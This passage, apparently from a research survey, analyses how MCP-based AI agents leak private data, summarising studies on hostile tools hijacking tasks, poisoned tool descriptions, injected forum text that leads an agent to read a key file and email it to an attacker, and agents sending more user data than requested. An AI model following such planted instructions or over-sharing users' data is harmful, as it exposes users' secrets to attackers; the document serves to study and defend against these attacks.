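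Servers of either kind can also request information from the user during a call. The specification provides a form for ordinary details, such as a username, and a separate method for sensitive ones, such as an API key. In the sensitive case, the client gives the user a web address, the user enters the key there, and the client is notified only of whether the user accepted the request. This keeps the key out of the client and the model's context. The user still has to decide whether to give the key to a server that the agent has just found.

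### Is launching a local server a design flaw?

The client starts a local server by running a command from its configuration. In 2026 the security company OX Security called this a design flaw in MCP. Anthropic called it expected behaviour that needs the user's permission.

A server's configuration looks like a harmless setting, but anyone who can supply one can run a command with the client's privileges. There is a good case for calling this a flaw. The client launches the command before exchanging any MCP messages, so the command runs even if there is no real server behind it. Model Context Protocol lists several risks, including that users can't see what the commands do and that attackers can make a harmful command look legitimate. Its strict rule on consent applies to clients that offer one-click installation, and it only recommends a sandbox. Every host developer therefore has to add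 protections that the protocol could have built in, and some will forget.

Running a local server means executing a command on the user's machine. The protocol cannot distinguish commands the user wants from those the user would refuse. A list of permitted programs would help only a little, because many useful programs can run any code they receive. Someone who can edit the client's settings can often change other files on the machine too, so control of the launch command may give them little additional access. The user or the host is in the best position to judge whether a command should run. For one-click installation, the client must show the complete command, including its arguments, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for explicit approval.

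Anthropic's position is convincing when users type the command into the configuration themselves. It is weaker when the configuration comes from a website's install button or a shared project folder, because the user may approve, without understanding it, a command that someone else wrote.

When an agent loads servers at run time, the user is further removed from the decision to start them. If the agent can edit its own configuration, text on a stranger's web page could lead the model to write the command that starts a server. The permission request would then appear in the middle of a job, when the user is trying to do something else, such as get an invoice. Docker avoids part of this problem by letting the agent choose only from a fixed catalogue, so the model doesn't have to compose a command. This doesn't settle whether the user should approve each server before it starts.

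### Handles, borrowed context and copied arguments

Until July, MCP had sessions, which let a server recognise that a series of requests belonged together. The new revision removes them, so a server that needs to remember something between requests now relies on an identifier, called a handle, that the model returns with later calls. Model Context Protocol describes this as an improvement on hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. This also makes it possible for the model to pass the handle to the wrong tool.

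Suppose the assistant has a handle for a half-finished bank transfer and copies it into the formatter's notes field. If the bank's server has no login, whoever runs the formatter can continue the transfer. If it has one, the Model Context Protocol forbids the server from accepting the handle as proof of identity. The server should store each handle with the user's identity, taken from the token, and refuse anyone else who presents it. The protocol describes such a handle as "a name, not a capability", which in Hardy's terms means that it identifies the transfer without authorising anyone to complete it.

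The ownership check stops a stranger from using a handle, but it can't stop the assistant from using the wrong one. If the designer has two transfers open, both handles belong to her, and hostile text might lead the model to swap them. The call would still pass the bank's check because the handle is valid and belongs to the right user. Handles do help with later investigation, since they appear in the arguments of each call, where a log can record them.

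Another pathway is sampling, a feature that lets a server request that the host run a prompt through its model and return the answer. A setting in the request specifies how much context to include. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enum ContextInclusion*, the value "allServers" requests context from every server the client is connected to. The formatter could use this value to request that the host add material from the accounts server and the mailbox to the formatter's prompt, and then receive the model's answer. This conflicts with the principle that servers should not be able to see into one another.

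The protocol's maintainers have been withdrawing the option in stages. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling with Tools* requires the request to fail unless the client has declared support for the option. *Deprecated Features* (2026) dates the option's deprecation to November 2025 and ties its removal to that of sampling as a whole, which can happen no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Until then, developers should not build on the option, but existing code may still work. According to *Sampling and roots*, the official Python library still supports sampling on every version of the protocol it uses.

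To replace sampling, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* advises server developers to call a model provider directly with their own key. The host then no longer has to assemble context for the server, but it also can't see the exchange. The formatter could send the designer's invoice to a model provider without the host or the designer knowing. The maintainers are also retiring roots, a feature that let clients tell servers which folders to work in. One suggested replacement is to pass folder names as tool arguments. The model would normally fill these in, so the folder names would also pass through the context.

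A tool's schema can also expose data to equipment between the client and a remote server. The server may mark an argument in the schema so that the client copies its value into a header of the web request, where load balancers and other equipment can read it to direct traffic. The Model Context Protocol advises developers not to mark passwords, keys or personal data, but a client only has to check that the marking has the correct form. If the formatter's developer marks the field for bank details, the client will expose them to that equipment even though the model sent them to the right tool.

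### Which rules an outsider can check

A pathway that a specification forbids can still exist in implementations that don't comply, and some violations are much easier to detect than others.

| Rule | How an outsider could find a violation |
|---|---|
| A server must not vary its tools by connection | Read the list twice in quick succession, over separate connections with the same credentials |
| A server must reject tokens meant for other servers | Send it one from a test account |
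| A server with a login must not accept a handle as proof of identity | Present one test account's handle from another |
| A client must show the full command before a one-click installation | Install a test server |
| A server must not pass the caller's token on | Read its code, or the logs of the service behind it |

Users often can't perform the last check, because the forwarding happens behind a remote server. Other rules are hard to test because they are vague. For example, servers must "sanitize" their output, and clients should validate results before the model reads them. An invoice can match its schema even if its notes contain a stranger's instruction, and the specification's tools page gives no test for distinguishing that instruction from an ordinary note.

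The Model Context Protocol project reports that its Ruby library passed 100 percent of the conformance tests for both versions it was scored on. Those results cover only part of the problem, because developers who build a server with the library still write much of the code that decides what happens to the data. The July revision is also new. At its release, the Rust library supported it only in beta, and Anthropic was still adding support across its Claude products. An agent may therefore use the July rules with one server and older rules with the next.

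Even if every component followed the specification perfectly, the designer could not be sure what happened to the data in her invoice. A formatter can publish the same list to everyone, check every token and forward none of them, and still keep a copy of the bank details it receives. The messages between client and server would not show that it had kept a copy.

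## Experiments with hostile tools

A dishonest invoice formatter could easily steal bank details, because the designer's assistant sends them to it as part of the task. Stealing data is harder for a hostile tool that the task doesn't need. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for a leak: the model selects the tool, the model passes it data from the context, and the tool's code sends that data to the attacker. Most experiments concentrate on one or two of these conditions, so a high success rate may not mean that data reached an attacker.

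### Becoming a step in the task

Models choose tools mainly by their descriptions. A hostile tool can be described as doing an honest tool's job better, but *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on hostile tools described as helping an honest one. In one test, an honest tool finds news about a company and expects its stock ticker, the short code that identifies it on an exchange. The hostile tool is described as turning company names into tickers, so the model calls it first and passes the result to the news tool. A hostile tool can also be described as a step to run after an honest one, such as checking its output for errors.

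GPT-4o-mini tended to call the helper when it had one, even though it knew the tickers and could use the news tool correctly without help. Li and colleagues think this happens because agents generally prefer information from a tool to what the model learned in training. That preference is usually sensible, since training data goes out of date.

The attacker in this study is a developer who gets one tool into the agent's pool, perhaps as part of a toolkit (a set of tools that programmers import together). LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, recommends importing whole toolkits. According to an earlier version of the paper by Li, Liao and Cui (2025), the attacker needs no knowledge of the agent's code or model.

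Li and colleagues define a successful hostile tool by two properties. Let S be the agent's context, T the honest tools, t the hostile tool, and T* the honest tools that the model would most likely select. The first property is exec(T, S) ≈ exec(T ∪ {t}, S), meaning the agent's output has much the same meaning with or without the hostile tool. The second is Pr(T* ∪ {t} | S) ≥ Pr(T* | S) + ε for some ε > 0, meaning the model is more likely to select T* together with the hostile tool than T* alone. The first property makes the attack hard to notice. It fits a tool that steals data better than one that alters results, because replacing a correct share price with a wrong one changes the output's meaning, even though both are share prices.

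### Chord's test of 66 tools

To test this on real tools, Li and colleagues built a program called Chord, which attacks one honest tool at a time:

1. Chord has a model, GPT-4o by default, write tasks that need the honest tool. The model also writes two hostile tools, one to run before the honest tool and one to run after it.
2. Chord runs a fresh agent on five tasks for each position and records whether the agent calls the hostile tool. If fewer than three of the five attempts succeed, Chord can rewrite the description and try again.
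3. If the agent called the hostile tool, Chord adds an argument that requests a piece of data connected with the task. It runs five rounds for each piece of data.
4. In another five rounds for each position, the hostile tool tries to alter what goes into the honest tool or what comes out of it.

The researchers started with 281 tools from LangChain and a similar framework, LlamaIndex. They were able to set up and run 66 of them after excluding tools that needed a paid account or an elaborate environment, such as a working online shop. They checked Chord's results by hand and found no false positives.

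| What happened at least once | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | All 66 | Share of the 50 hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent called the hostile tool | 27 | 23 | 50 (76%) | – |
| The hostile tool obtained data | 27 | 21 | 48 (73%) | 96% |
| The hostile tool altered data | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) | 90% |

Li and colleagues round the first two totals down to 75 and 72 percent. Their introduction describes the 72 and 68 percent as shares of the hijacked tools, but the counts show that they are shares of all 66 tools. If only the hijacked tools are counted, a hostile tool that got into the task nearly always obtained something at least once.

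The "at least once" criterion is easy to meet. With five rounds in each of two positions, a hostile tool that the agent called only 10 percent of the time would count as a success with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. For most of the hijacked tools, the rate was well above 10 percent. The median rate was 100 percent in both frameworks when the hostile tool was placed before the honest one, and 60 percent in LangChain and 80 percent in LlamaIndex when it was placed after.

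An honest tool that counts as hijacked in this study is not itself flawed. An agent would make the same calls to an honest ticker converter with the same description, so the 76 percent largely measures how readily an agent accepts help. Chord also writes a new hostile tool for each target and uses only tasks that need the target, whereas a real attacker would more often have one tool for many users and no control over their tasks. The figure is therefore the share of honest tools that can be hijacked by a hostile tool written specifically for them, not an estimate of how often agents in use are attacked. *We Faked a Tool. It Hijacked an AI Agent*, a web page that has not been peer reviewed, reports a replication of Chord.

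Li and colleagues also tested hostile tools that compete directly with honest ones. They rewrote tool descriptions to suit a model's preferences, then let the model choose between the rewritten tool and an honest one. They tested 18 honest tools with four models, and in 60 of the 72 pairings the model used the rewritten tool more than half the time. List order explained some of this, since Llama 3.1 tended to call whichever tool came first. Two honest search tools mostly withstood this competition, apparently because their original descriptions already had qualities that models favour.

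### What the model hands over

A tool's developer decides what data the tool requests through its arguments. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user wants to find the airport nearest to a place. The hostile tool is presented as a way to check the location, and it requests the user's current address for comparison. The model supplied the address whenever it was in the context. The developer can put the request in the tool's description, an argument's description, or only an argument's name.

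The data in these tests varied widely in sensitivity, from home addresses, medical searches and the contents of documents to the names of public companies and the titles of research papers. Chord counted a theft if the hostile tool obtained any item connected with the task, so not all of the 48 tools involved the theft of private data. A ticker converter, for example, needs the company's name to work, so even a legitimate one would receive it.

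Position mattered more here. In LangChain, hostile tools obtained data at a median rate of 100 percent when placed before the honest tool and 30 percent when placed after it. In LlamaIndex, the medians were 80 and 60 percent. Li and colleagues give rates for single tools in the earlier version. A hostile tool placed after one that searches research papers ran and obtained data in every round. One placed after a tool that only makes the agent wait ran in one round of five and obtained no data.

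A hostile tool that can receive data can usually also return altered data. If it runs before an honest tool, it can change what that tool looks up. In the tests, one hostile tool replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's, so the honest tool would have fetched accurate figures for the wrong company. A hostile tool that runs afterward can change the results, and one in the tests raised share prices by 10 percent. Half of the affected honest tools had their data altered in at least two of five rounds.

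A tool that runs on the user's machine can often open the user's files itself, so it may not need the model to pass it anything. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, from stealing files that hold passwords and keys to slowing the machine down. Only two, which both copy the prompt and the agent's steps, depend on what the model passes to the tool. For the other eleven, an attacker only needs the agent to run the tool.

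### Sending it out

The last condition is often the easiest to meet. If the tool runs on the attacker's server, the attacker has the data as soon as the call arrives. A local tool has to make its own connection, but many honest tools also contact a server to do their work, so the connection alone doesn't look suspicious. Network restrictions can block a local tool's connection, but they can't recover data the model has already sent to a remote tool.

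Hu and colleagues studied how hard it is to write code for hostile tools. Their program prompts a coding model for a tool with a given harmful behaviour, checks that the result works and differs from earlier ones, and tries again if either check fails. Each working tool cost an average of 1.3 cents with GPT-4o, 1.7 cents with GPT-5.2, 1.6 cents with Gemini 3 Pro and 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, even though developers train such models to refuse harmful requests. The researchers produced 1,300 tools that did only harm and hid harmful code in 5,727 real tools. Existing scanners missed many of these and wrongly flagged harmless tools. The experiment did not measure how often an agent would select a hostile tool.

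### A description can work without a call

The three conditions cover only data that leaves through the hostile tool, but data can also leave by other routes. The model reads the tool descriptions before it decides what to call, and the joke in the Embrace The Red test came from the description of a tool that Claude never called. *Think Twice Before You Act* describes the more serious version, in which one tool's description steers how the agent uses the others, even if the agent never calls that tool.

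Suppose the designer's assistant has a hostile tool for converting currencies, and its description includes the claim that company policy requires a copy of every invoice to go to a certain address. The designer bills a local client, so the assistant has no reason to convert anything. If the model acts on the claim, it sends the copy with the legitimate mail tool. The currency server receives no call, so its log is empty. The mail server receives a valid request from a program with permission to send mail. The protocol's rule that servers can't look into one another still holds, because the host itself placed the currency server's text where it could affect the use of the mail tool.

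In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how seven host applications, including Claude Desktop and Cline, handle four kinds of poisoned tool description. Five of the seven didn't automatically check a description before passing it to the model. Six ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same attack could succeed in one application and fail in another. These results show that the application makes a difference. Huang and colleagues also conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their tests can't establish that because they hardly varied the model.

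### Do newer models resist?

GPT-4o, the main model in the Chord study, dates from 2024 and is several generations behind the leading models of late 2026. Li and colleagues also ran their LangChain attacks on two open models. When the hostile tool was placed before the honest one, GPT-4o called it in 75 percent of attempts, GPT-OSS-120B in 58 percent and Llama-4-Scout in 26 percent. When it was placed after the honest one, the rates were 42, 21 and 14 percent. The researchers think models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable because they understand how the hostile tool is meant to fit into the task. Llama-4-Scout often avoided the attack by making calls in the wrong order or with invalid arguments, errors that would also disrupt honest tasks. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, and the hostile tools may have worked better on GPT-4o because it wrote them.

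A broader test, MCPTox, covers 20 agents and 1,312 attacks through tool descriptions, based on 353 real tools. Huang and colleagues report that the highest success rate was 72.8 percent, on OpenAI's o1-mini, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3 percent of the time. At least 24 percent of the attempts on o1-mini ended in neither success nor refusal, so the model must have ignored the instruction or failed to carry it out. Both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are old by now.

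Jia and colleagues found in 2026 that a hostile tool could still obtain users' prompts, conversation histories and lists of installed tools from agents, and that existing defences did not reliably prevent it. The evidence is less complete for newer models than for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested only against poisoned descriptions, and the MalTool study used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to write hostile tools but did not test whether they could resist them. A rate measured on GPT-4o may therefore be too high or too low for a current model.

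### Filtering tools and training models

Li and colleagues repeated their attacks on ten honest tools, testing four defences one at a time. One removes tools that seem unnecessary for the user's request, and another strips unneeded data from the arguments. A third marks tool results so that the model treats them as data, and the fourth scans the results for hidden instructions. When the hostile tool was placed before the honest one, the agent called it in 78 percent of attempts without a defence and in 60 to 77 percent with one. When it was placed after the honest tool, the rate was 73 percent without a defence and 57 to 79 percent with one.

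Each rate comes from at most 50 attempts, so chance alone could move it by ten points or more. The test is large enough to show that none of the four stops the attack, but too small to tell whether any of them helps a little. They may be weak because the hostile tool's results contain no instructions for a scanner to find, and the data it requests looks relevant to the task. The filter for unnecessary tools did best, according to Li and colleagues in the earlier version, but it sometimes removed the honest tool as well. When a user wanted stock prices, it removed both the hostile tool and the search engine the agent needed to find the prices.

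Li and colleagues also tested two systems that restrict the agent more tightly. IsolateGPT runs each tool in its own environment, but a model still plans the task from the tools' descriptions. In all ten runs, the model scheduled a hostile fare calculator directly after a legitimate fare finder. IsolateGPT prompts the user before one tool gets another's data, so the attack also depends on the user's approval. The other system, ACE, plans the task before it accesses the real tools, then finds the closest match for each step. The hostile tool's description matched better than the legitimate one's, and ACE always chose the hostile tool. Each test used a single hostile tool that the researchers had written.

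Developers can also fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples, so that it resists attacks. Jia and colleagues tested models trained this way. The training can make attacks less successful, but the models often became worse at selecting legitimate tools for ordinary tasks.

A model can learn to ignore any orders it finds in a web page, because web pages aren't supposed to direct the agent. But a tool's description is supposed to influence when the model uses the tool. Li and colleagues found honest LangChain tools whose descriptions include instructions, in capital letters, to always use them. A model that learns to distrust such wording will therefore pass over some honest tools, but it will accept some hostile ones if it learns to trust the wording. Training also can't give the model facts that are missing from a description. For example, a ticker converter's description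 can be accurate without disclosing that its server records every company the user looks up.

### Installed beforehand or loaded during the task

Nearly all these experiments begin with the hostile tool already in place. Li and colleagues fix the pool of tools when the developer configures the agent, and Hu and colleagues assume that the user has installed the tool. None of the experiments described here compares a hostile tool installed from the start with the same tool loaded during the task. They measure the risk of having a hostile tool among benign ones, but not how much loading it at run time adds to that risk.

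In one example from the earlier version of the Chord study, Li and colleagues gave a hostile tool a harmless built-in description that presented it as a way to tidy up locations for Yelp, a business directory. Agents usually ignored the tool. But the program could fetch a new description from the attacker's server when it started, and with that description the agent called the tool before using Yelp. Unlike the old description, the new one gave the model a direct order, so the change in wording may explain the whole difference. The example still shows that a reviewer who reads the tool's code can approve one description while the model reads another.

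Other researchers have studied tools that change over time. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rostamzadeh and colleagues on servers that behave well until users trust them. Huang and colleagues cite tests by Song and colleagues that include "rug pulls", in which a tool turns hostile after approval. This work is relevant to silent changes, which differ from the case where a tool is hostile from the start but arrives in the middle of a task.

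Loading tools at run time could raise or lower the rates. With tool search, a hostile description can't affect the model until a search returns it, so the tool first has to rank above other tools in the catalogue. In Chord's tests, the tool was in the pool from the start. On the other hand, an agent that needs a ticker will search for a tool that supplies one, and the search is designed to return a helper with a suitable description, even a hostile one. No developer or user then has to install it by mistake. The tool may also load after the agent has opened private files, when the context holds more data worth stealing. A direct test would keep the wording, the task and the private data the same, and vary only when the definition enters the context.

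## Program analysis of flows between honest tools

Private data can reach the wrong party even when every tool is honest and nobody is attacking. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Shortwave, an email assistant, who wanted to share a workspace ID from a setup email with a collaborator. The assistant sent the ID along with access tokens from the same email. Another user asked Pokee, an AI agent, to find a Zoom account ID in a spreadsheet and email it to a course provider. Pokee sent the whole record, including the user's phone number and email address. In both cases the reading and mail tools worked correctly, but the model passed more data between them than the user had asked it to share.

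Program analysis finds where data can go by examining a program's code or watching it run. An agent's model may connect its tools differently each time, so researchers first identify the connections the model could make, then run the agent to see what data it sends.

### A cross-tool call graph

A call graph shows which functions in a program call which others. The cross-tool version that Lin and colleagues use has an arrow for each possible flow of data, like the earlier count of combinations, which connected every pair of tools. AgentRaft, their testing program, removes most of these arrows in two steps:

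1. It compares data types, such as text, numbers and lists. A pair survives if the first function's output has the type the second one expects, contains it, is contained in it or can be converted to it.
2. A language model reads the descriptions and argument names of the surviving pairs and discards those that make no sense together. For example, a function that reads email and one that reads files both handle text, but an email's contents are not normally a file name.

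Lin and colleagues tested four agents, whose graphs had 107 functions in total. Connecting every pair of functions within each agent would give 2,898 arrows. AgentRaft kept 312, of which the researchers judged 301 correct, and it missed 20. Most of the missed arrows represented dependencies that the functions' interfaces don't declare.

This pruning works better for finding accidents than for finding attacks. It keeps an arrow if a sensible task might use it, but hostile text can lead a model to do things that no sensible task requires. The model can also paste almost anything into a free-text field.

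The researchers then labelled 60 functions as sources, which return information about the user, and 24 as sinks, which send data to others. From each source, AgentRaft follows the arrows and records every route that reaches a sink without visiting the same function twice. In the designer's case, one route would run from the file reader straight to the mail tool, and another would pass through the invoice formatter. The search found 608 such routes, which the paper terms "call chains".

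### Generated requests and taint tracking

A route in the graph is only one the agent might take, so AgentRaft writes requests that should make the agent follow it. Each arrow has a template for one step of the task, and a language model joins the steps and fills in realistic file names and recipients. AgentRaft also creates the user's files from simulated personal and business data. It picks a few fields for the user to request and leaves the rest in the file as bait. Of the 3,035 requests it generated, about five per route, 94 percent led the agent through the intended calls.

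Requests written without the graph did much worse. In the office agent, they uncovered at most a fifth of the 94 leaking routes after 300 attempts, while AgentRaft uncovered about 99 percent after 150. But AgentRaft also reported 94 leaking routes for that agent in the full test, so the 99 percent seems to measure how quickly AgentRaft finds its own results again, not how few leaks it misses.

While the agent runs, AgentRaft uses taint tracking, marking data by origin and following the marks as the data moves. When a source returns a record, AgentRaft marks every field the user didn't ask to send. It then reads the log of tool calls and marks each argument that derives from a marked field. A marked argument that reaches a sink is a candidate leak.

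In an ordinary program, taint tracking can follow each copy of marked data exactly because every copy is an instruction in the code. It can't follow marked data through a language model this way. AgentRaft has to compare the model's input and output and infer from their meaning whether one came from the other. A card number copied digit for digit is easy to match, but "the client is three months behind" is harder to trace to a column of dates. Denning's implicit flows, such as reminders that go only to clients who haven't paid, are harder still because no marked field appears in the message.

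### Which fields should not have gone

Some of what an agent sends beyond the request may be necessary, so Lin and colleagues don't count all of it as over-exposed. Let R be the data the source returned, S the data that reached the sink, U the data the user intended to send, and N the data the task needed. The over-exposed data is (S \ (U ∪ N)) ∩ R, meaning all data from the source that reached the sink although the user didn't intend to send it and the task didn't need it. The "∩ R" excludes anything that didn't come from the source, such as a greeting the model wrote.

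Suppose a payment record contains the date, amount, payer's name, billing address, card number and security code. The designer asks the assistant to email the date and amount to her accountant, and the task needs nothing else. If the assistant pastes in the whole record, S has six fields, U has two and N has none, so 6 − 2 = 4 fields are over-exposed. If the accountant needs the payer's name to match payments, the name belongs in N and the number of over-exposed fields falls to three.

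The designer may never have mentioned how her accountant matches payments, so deciding what belongs in N requires judgment. AgentRaft uses a majority vote among three models, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model receives the request, the data sent, a description of the sink, and principles from European, Californian and Chinese privacy law.

Lin and colleagues checked the panel by hand on 100 requests from the office agent. Working alone, the three models wrongly flagged 32, 38 and 42 of the 94 necessary fields, while the panel wrongly flagged only four. Voting on the same answers can't produce that result, because the models made 112 wrong flags between them. Even if these were spread as favourably as possible, all three models would have wrongly flagged the same nine fields. The panel must have given new answers or worked under different instructions, unless one of the figures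 is wrong. The sample also came only from requests that AgentRaft had already flagged, so it can't show how many leaks the panel missed elsewhere.

### Why 57 percent is not a leak rate

AgentRaft found over-exposed data on 347 of the 608 routes (57.07 percent). The rate was 39 percent for the data-analysis agent and 61 to 63 percent for the other three, which handled office work, software development and social media. Of the 2,756 fields counted, 1,803 (65.42 percent) were over-exposed.

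These percentages come from four agents with 121 functions in total, not from a survey of the whole market. The paper describes its environment as derived from 6,675 real tools, which the researchers collected from a public directory and used to identify the four most common kinds of work. They then built an agent for each.

A route counted as leaking if at least one of its requests leaked. Of the 3,035 requests, 1,158 (38 percent) leaked, and the field figure covers only those. If the other 1,877 requests had each sent as many fields as the leaking ones, all of them legitimate, the share of leaked fields across all requests would be about 25 percent. If they had sent only as many legitimate fields as the leaking requests did, the share would be about 42 percent.

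The list of sinks is also broad. Besides sending email and posting messages, it includes writing a local file, adding a browser bookmark and drawing a chart. Copying a card number into a chart doesn't necessarily disclose the number to anyone, though it may be careless.

AgentRaft generated the requests and files to look for leaks, so the files always held something sensitive that the user hadn't asked for. In ordinary use, files will often contain less of this data, and requests may be vaguer than AgentRaft's, which specified exactly which fields to send. Still, in these tests an agent running on GPT-5.1 often sent more than an explicit request called for. Estimating how often this happens in daily use would require sampling real tasks, and Lin and colleagues note that outsiders can't get the detailed logs of commercial agents.

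### Outside text that puts honest tools to work

In AgentRaft's tests, no outsider was trying to obtain the data. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Server*, keep the tools honest but add an attacker who can put text where an agent will read it, such as in a forum post or a shared document. The attacker can't tamper with the host, the model or any server, and doesn't know which tools the victim has. Zhao and colleagues call the result a parasitic toolchain, and it has three stages:

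1. In parasitic ingestion, an honest tool brings the attacker's text into the context as part of an ordinary task.
2. In privacy collection, the model follows that text and uses another honest tool to read private files, emails or chat histories.
3. In privacy disclosure, the model sends what it has collected to the attacker through a tool with network access.

In one example, a user asks for the latest posts on a topic, and one post contains instructions presented as a routine diagnostic. The assistant follows them. It opens a local configuration file that holds keys to other services, then emails the file's contents to the attacker. If the host runs tool calls without asking the user for approval, the user sees only the list of posts.

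Zhao and colleagues classify tools by the stage they could serve in an attack chain: external ingestion, privacy access or network access. These stages match the intake tools, private readers and senders in the earlier count. In a census of 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers, Zhao and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit 1,062 of the tools (8.7 percent) in such a chain. Those tools were on 370 of the servers (27.2 percent).

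A tool can be in that group because it does its job properly. A mail tool, for example, has to send mail. The census therefore counts tools that could be used as part of an attack, not faulty tools. Like Pynt's sample, it can't show which servers people use together.

Zhao and colleagues also demonstrate complete attacks, which show that the parts can work together. They blame MCP for not separating outside text from decisions about tools and for not limiting what each tool may do in a given task, although agents without MCP can have the same weakness.

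The attacker doesn't know what tools the victim has, so the planted text works only if it happens to reach an agent with the right ones. An agent that can search a catalogue may not need to have them already. If the text leads the model to look for a tool that sends data, the agent could load that tool while running, and an attack that would have failed could succeed. A closed catalogue with no such tool would prevent this.

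### Flows inside a server

Hou and colleagues use a program called MCP-BiFlow to trace how data moves inside each tool, which a diagram of the connections between tools doesn't show. The program reads a server's code without running it. It follows a call's arguments forward to see whether they can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It also works backward from the tool's result to see whether any of it came from an outside source, such as a web page.

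General-purpose analyzers have trouble finding where to start their analysis because developers connect a tool's name to its code in many different ways. MCP-BiFlow recognises 10 ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of directing a call to the right code. It found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in a test. The best of four other analyzers found 11, and CodeQL, a widely used analyzer, found one with its default settings.

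Hou and colleagues then ran it on 15,452 servers and got 549 groups of possible problems. They reviewed these manually and confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, about 0.6 percent of those examined. In most of the candidates rejected in the first round of review, the caller didn't really control the address that the server contacted. Of the confirmed paths, 111 led to code execution. One was in a text editor that put a folder's name into a system command without checking it properly. Another server downloaded vulnerability reports and ran part of the data as code.

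Eight of the 32 known cases combined both directions. In one, a server for managing Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines) returned log text that could influence a later tool call. The text left the server as a result, passed through the model, and came back as an argument. MCP-BiFlow can analyse the flow out of the server and the flow back in, but it analyses one server at a time and doesn't cover the step through the model that connects them. It can also miss code that a server generates while running.

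### Fuzzing a chain of tools

Fuzzing means running a program on many unusual inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) apply it to chains of tools. Several of them also worked on AgentRaft, and the two programs have much in common, but ChainFuzzer starts by finding tools whose inputs can reach a risky operation, then works backward to the tools that could supply those inputs.

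ChainFuzzer also adds an arrow when one tool can store something that another can later read or run. Comparing one tool's results with another's arguments would miss these connections. For example, if one tool saves a web page to a file and another later runs that file, the second tool's arguments contain only the file's name, and the dangerous content goes through the disk.

ChainFuzzer had to revise its requests repeatedly to get the agent to follow a chosen chain. After each failed run, a model compares the agent's calls with the planned ones and edits the request, for example by adding a missing step. On a sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the chain in 27 percent of runs with the first drafts of the requests and in 95 percent with the revised ones. ChainFuzzer then inserts a test input and checks whether it reaches the risky operation.

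Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents, and 302 of the vulnerabilities (83 percent) needed more than one tool. All involved running commands or code, manipulating a database query or a page template, or making the agent send a request to a forbidden address. ChainFuzzer doesn't check for private data sent to the wrong person, so it would not report a harmless-looking email containing a card number.

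The harmful input came from the agent's own user in 225 of the 365 cases and from outside material, such as web pages, in the other 140. Attacks by users matter to a company that offers an agent to the public, but the designer has little reason to attack her own assistant. When the model refused a test input, ChainFuzzer tried new versions of it. Without these retries it confirmed only 132 vulnerabilities, so the figure of 365 describes what the tools allow once a model has stopped refusing.

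### The 253 vulnerabilities reported in October 2026

*ToFu*, by Ananto and colleagues, tests tools one at a time, so the 253 vulnerabilities it found in 118 MCP servers are not pathways between tools. Divya (2026) reported the findings on 13 October in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*.

ToFu compares what a tool does with its description. If a tool is described as reading files in one folder, ToFu tries to make it open a file somewhere else. Opening that file counts as a bug even if the tool never crashes. The researchers tested each tool for 60 seconds and got 508 candidate bugs. Manual review removed 103 that weren't vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates, leaving 253 bugs. These affect 343 tools because the same bug can appear in several.

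Most of the 253 have little to do with stealing data, and only five were classed as data exfiltration. In 115, a tool repeated its input without neutralising characters that another program might treat as code, and in 58, an input could forge entries in a log. Another 64 let a tool reach files outside its permitted folder. These directly affect any graph of pathways, because a reviewer who trusts the tool's description will mark it as reading one harmless folder when it can read much more.

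The 118 servers are 43 percent of the 273 that ran successfully, far above the 0.6 percent that Hou and colleagues confirmed. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies define a bug. Only ten of the 253 bugs were command injections or requests to forbidden addresses, while nearly everything Hou and colleagues confirmed involved running code. The 273 servers were also an unusual group, because many that needed credentials or an outside service dropped out. Servers for mailboxes and customer accounts usually need credentials, so the test probably left out many of the tools with the most private data.

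| Study | What it detects | How it confirms a finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Unneeded data sent along a chain of tools | Runs the agent and has a panel of models judge | Routes that no sensible task would use |
| Hou and colleagues | Unsafe flows inside one server | Manual review of the code path | The model's copying between servers |
| Wu and colleagues | Harmful input that reaches a risky operation | Runs the agent and checks the effect | Private data sent by permitted means |
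| Ananto and colleagues | Tools that break their own descriptions | Runs each tool, then manual review | Leaks that need several tools |

### When a new tool arrives

AgentRaft and ChainFuzzer both build their graphs from a fixed set of tools before testing starts, and neither has a step for updating its graph while the agent works. The leaks they found therefore show what can go wrong with several tools, but none depended on loading a tool at run time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their graph may need frequent checking where tools appear or change during a run.

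Adding a new tool to the graph should be fairly easy in principle, because the old arrows stay valid as long as the old tools don't change. The office agent's graph has 22 functions, so a new one could add at most 44 arrows. A program could compare data types, have a model judge the remaining pairs, and search only for routes through the new function. But AgentRaft relies on hand-labelled sources and sinks, so an automatic version would also have to decide whether the new tool is a source or a sink.

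Testing the new routes takes longer. The office agent has 14 sources, so a new sending tool that can receive data from all of them adds at least 14 routes. At five requests per route, that makes at least 70 requests. AgentRaft took about 29 minutes to generate and run 150 requests, so 70 would take about 14 minutes. The designer is unlikely to wait that long for an invoice, and an agent that loads several tools in one task would repeat the delay for each one.

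If the catalogue is closed, the operator could draw all the graph's arrows in advance, and the host would only have to look up the arrows between a new tool and the tools already loaded. An unannounced change to a server could still make the graph wrong, because AgentRaft draws the arrows from descriptions and data types, which may stay the same when the server starts forwarding its data elsewhere.

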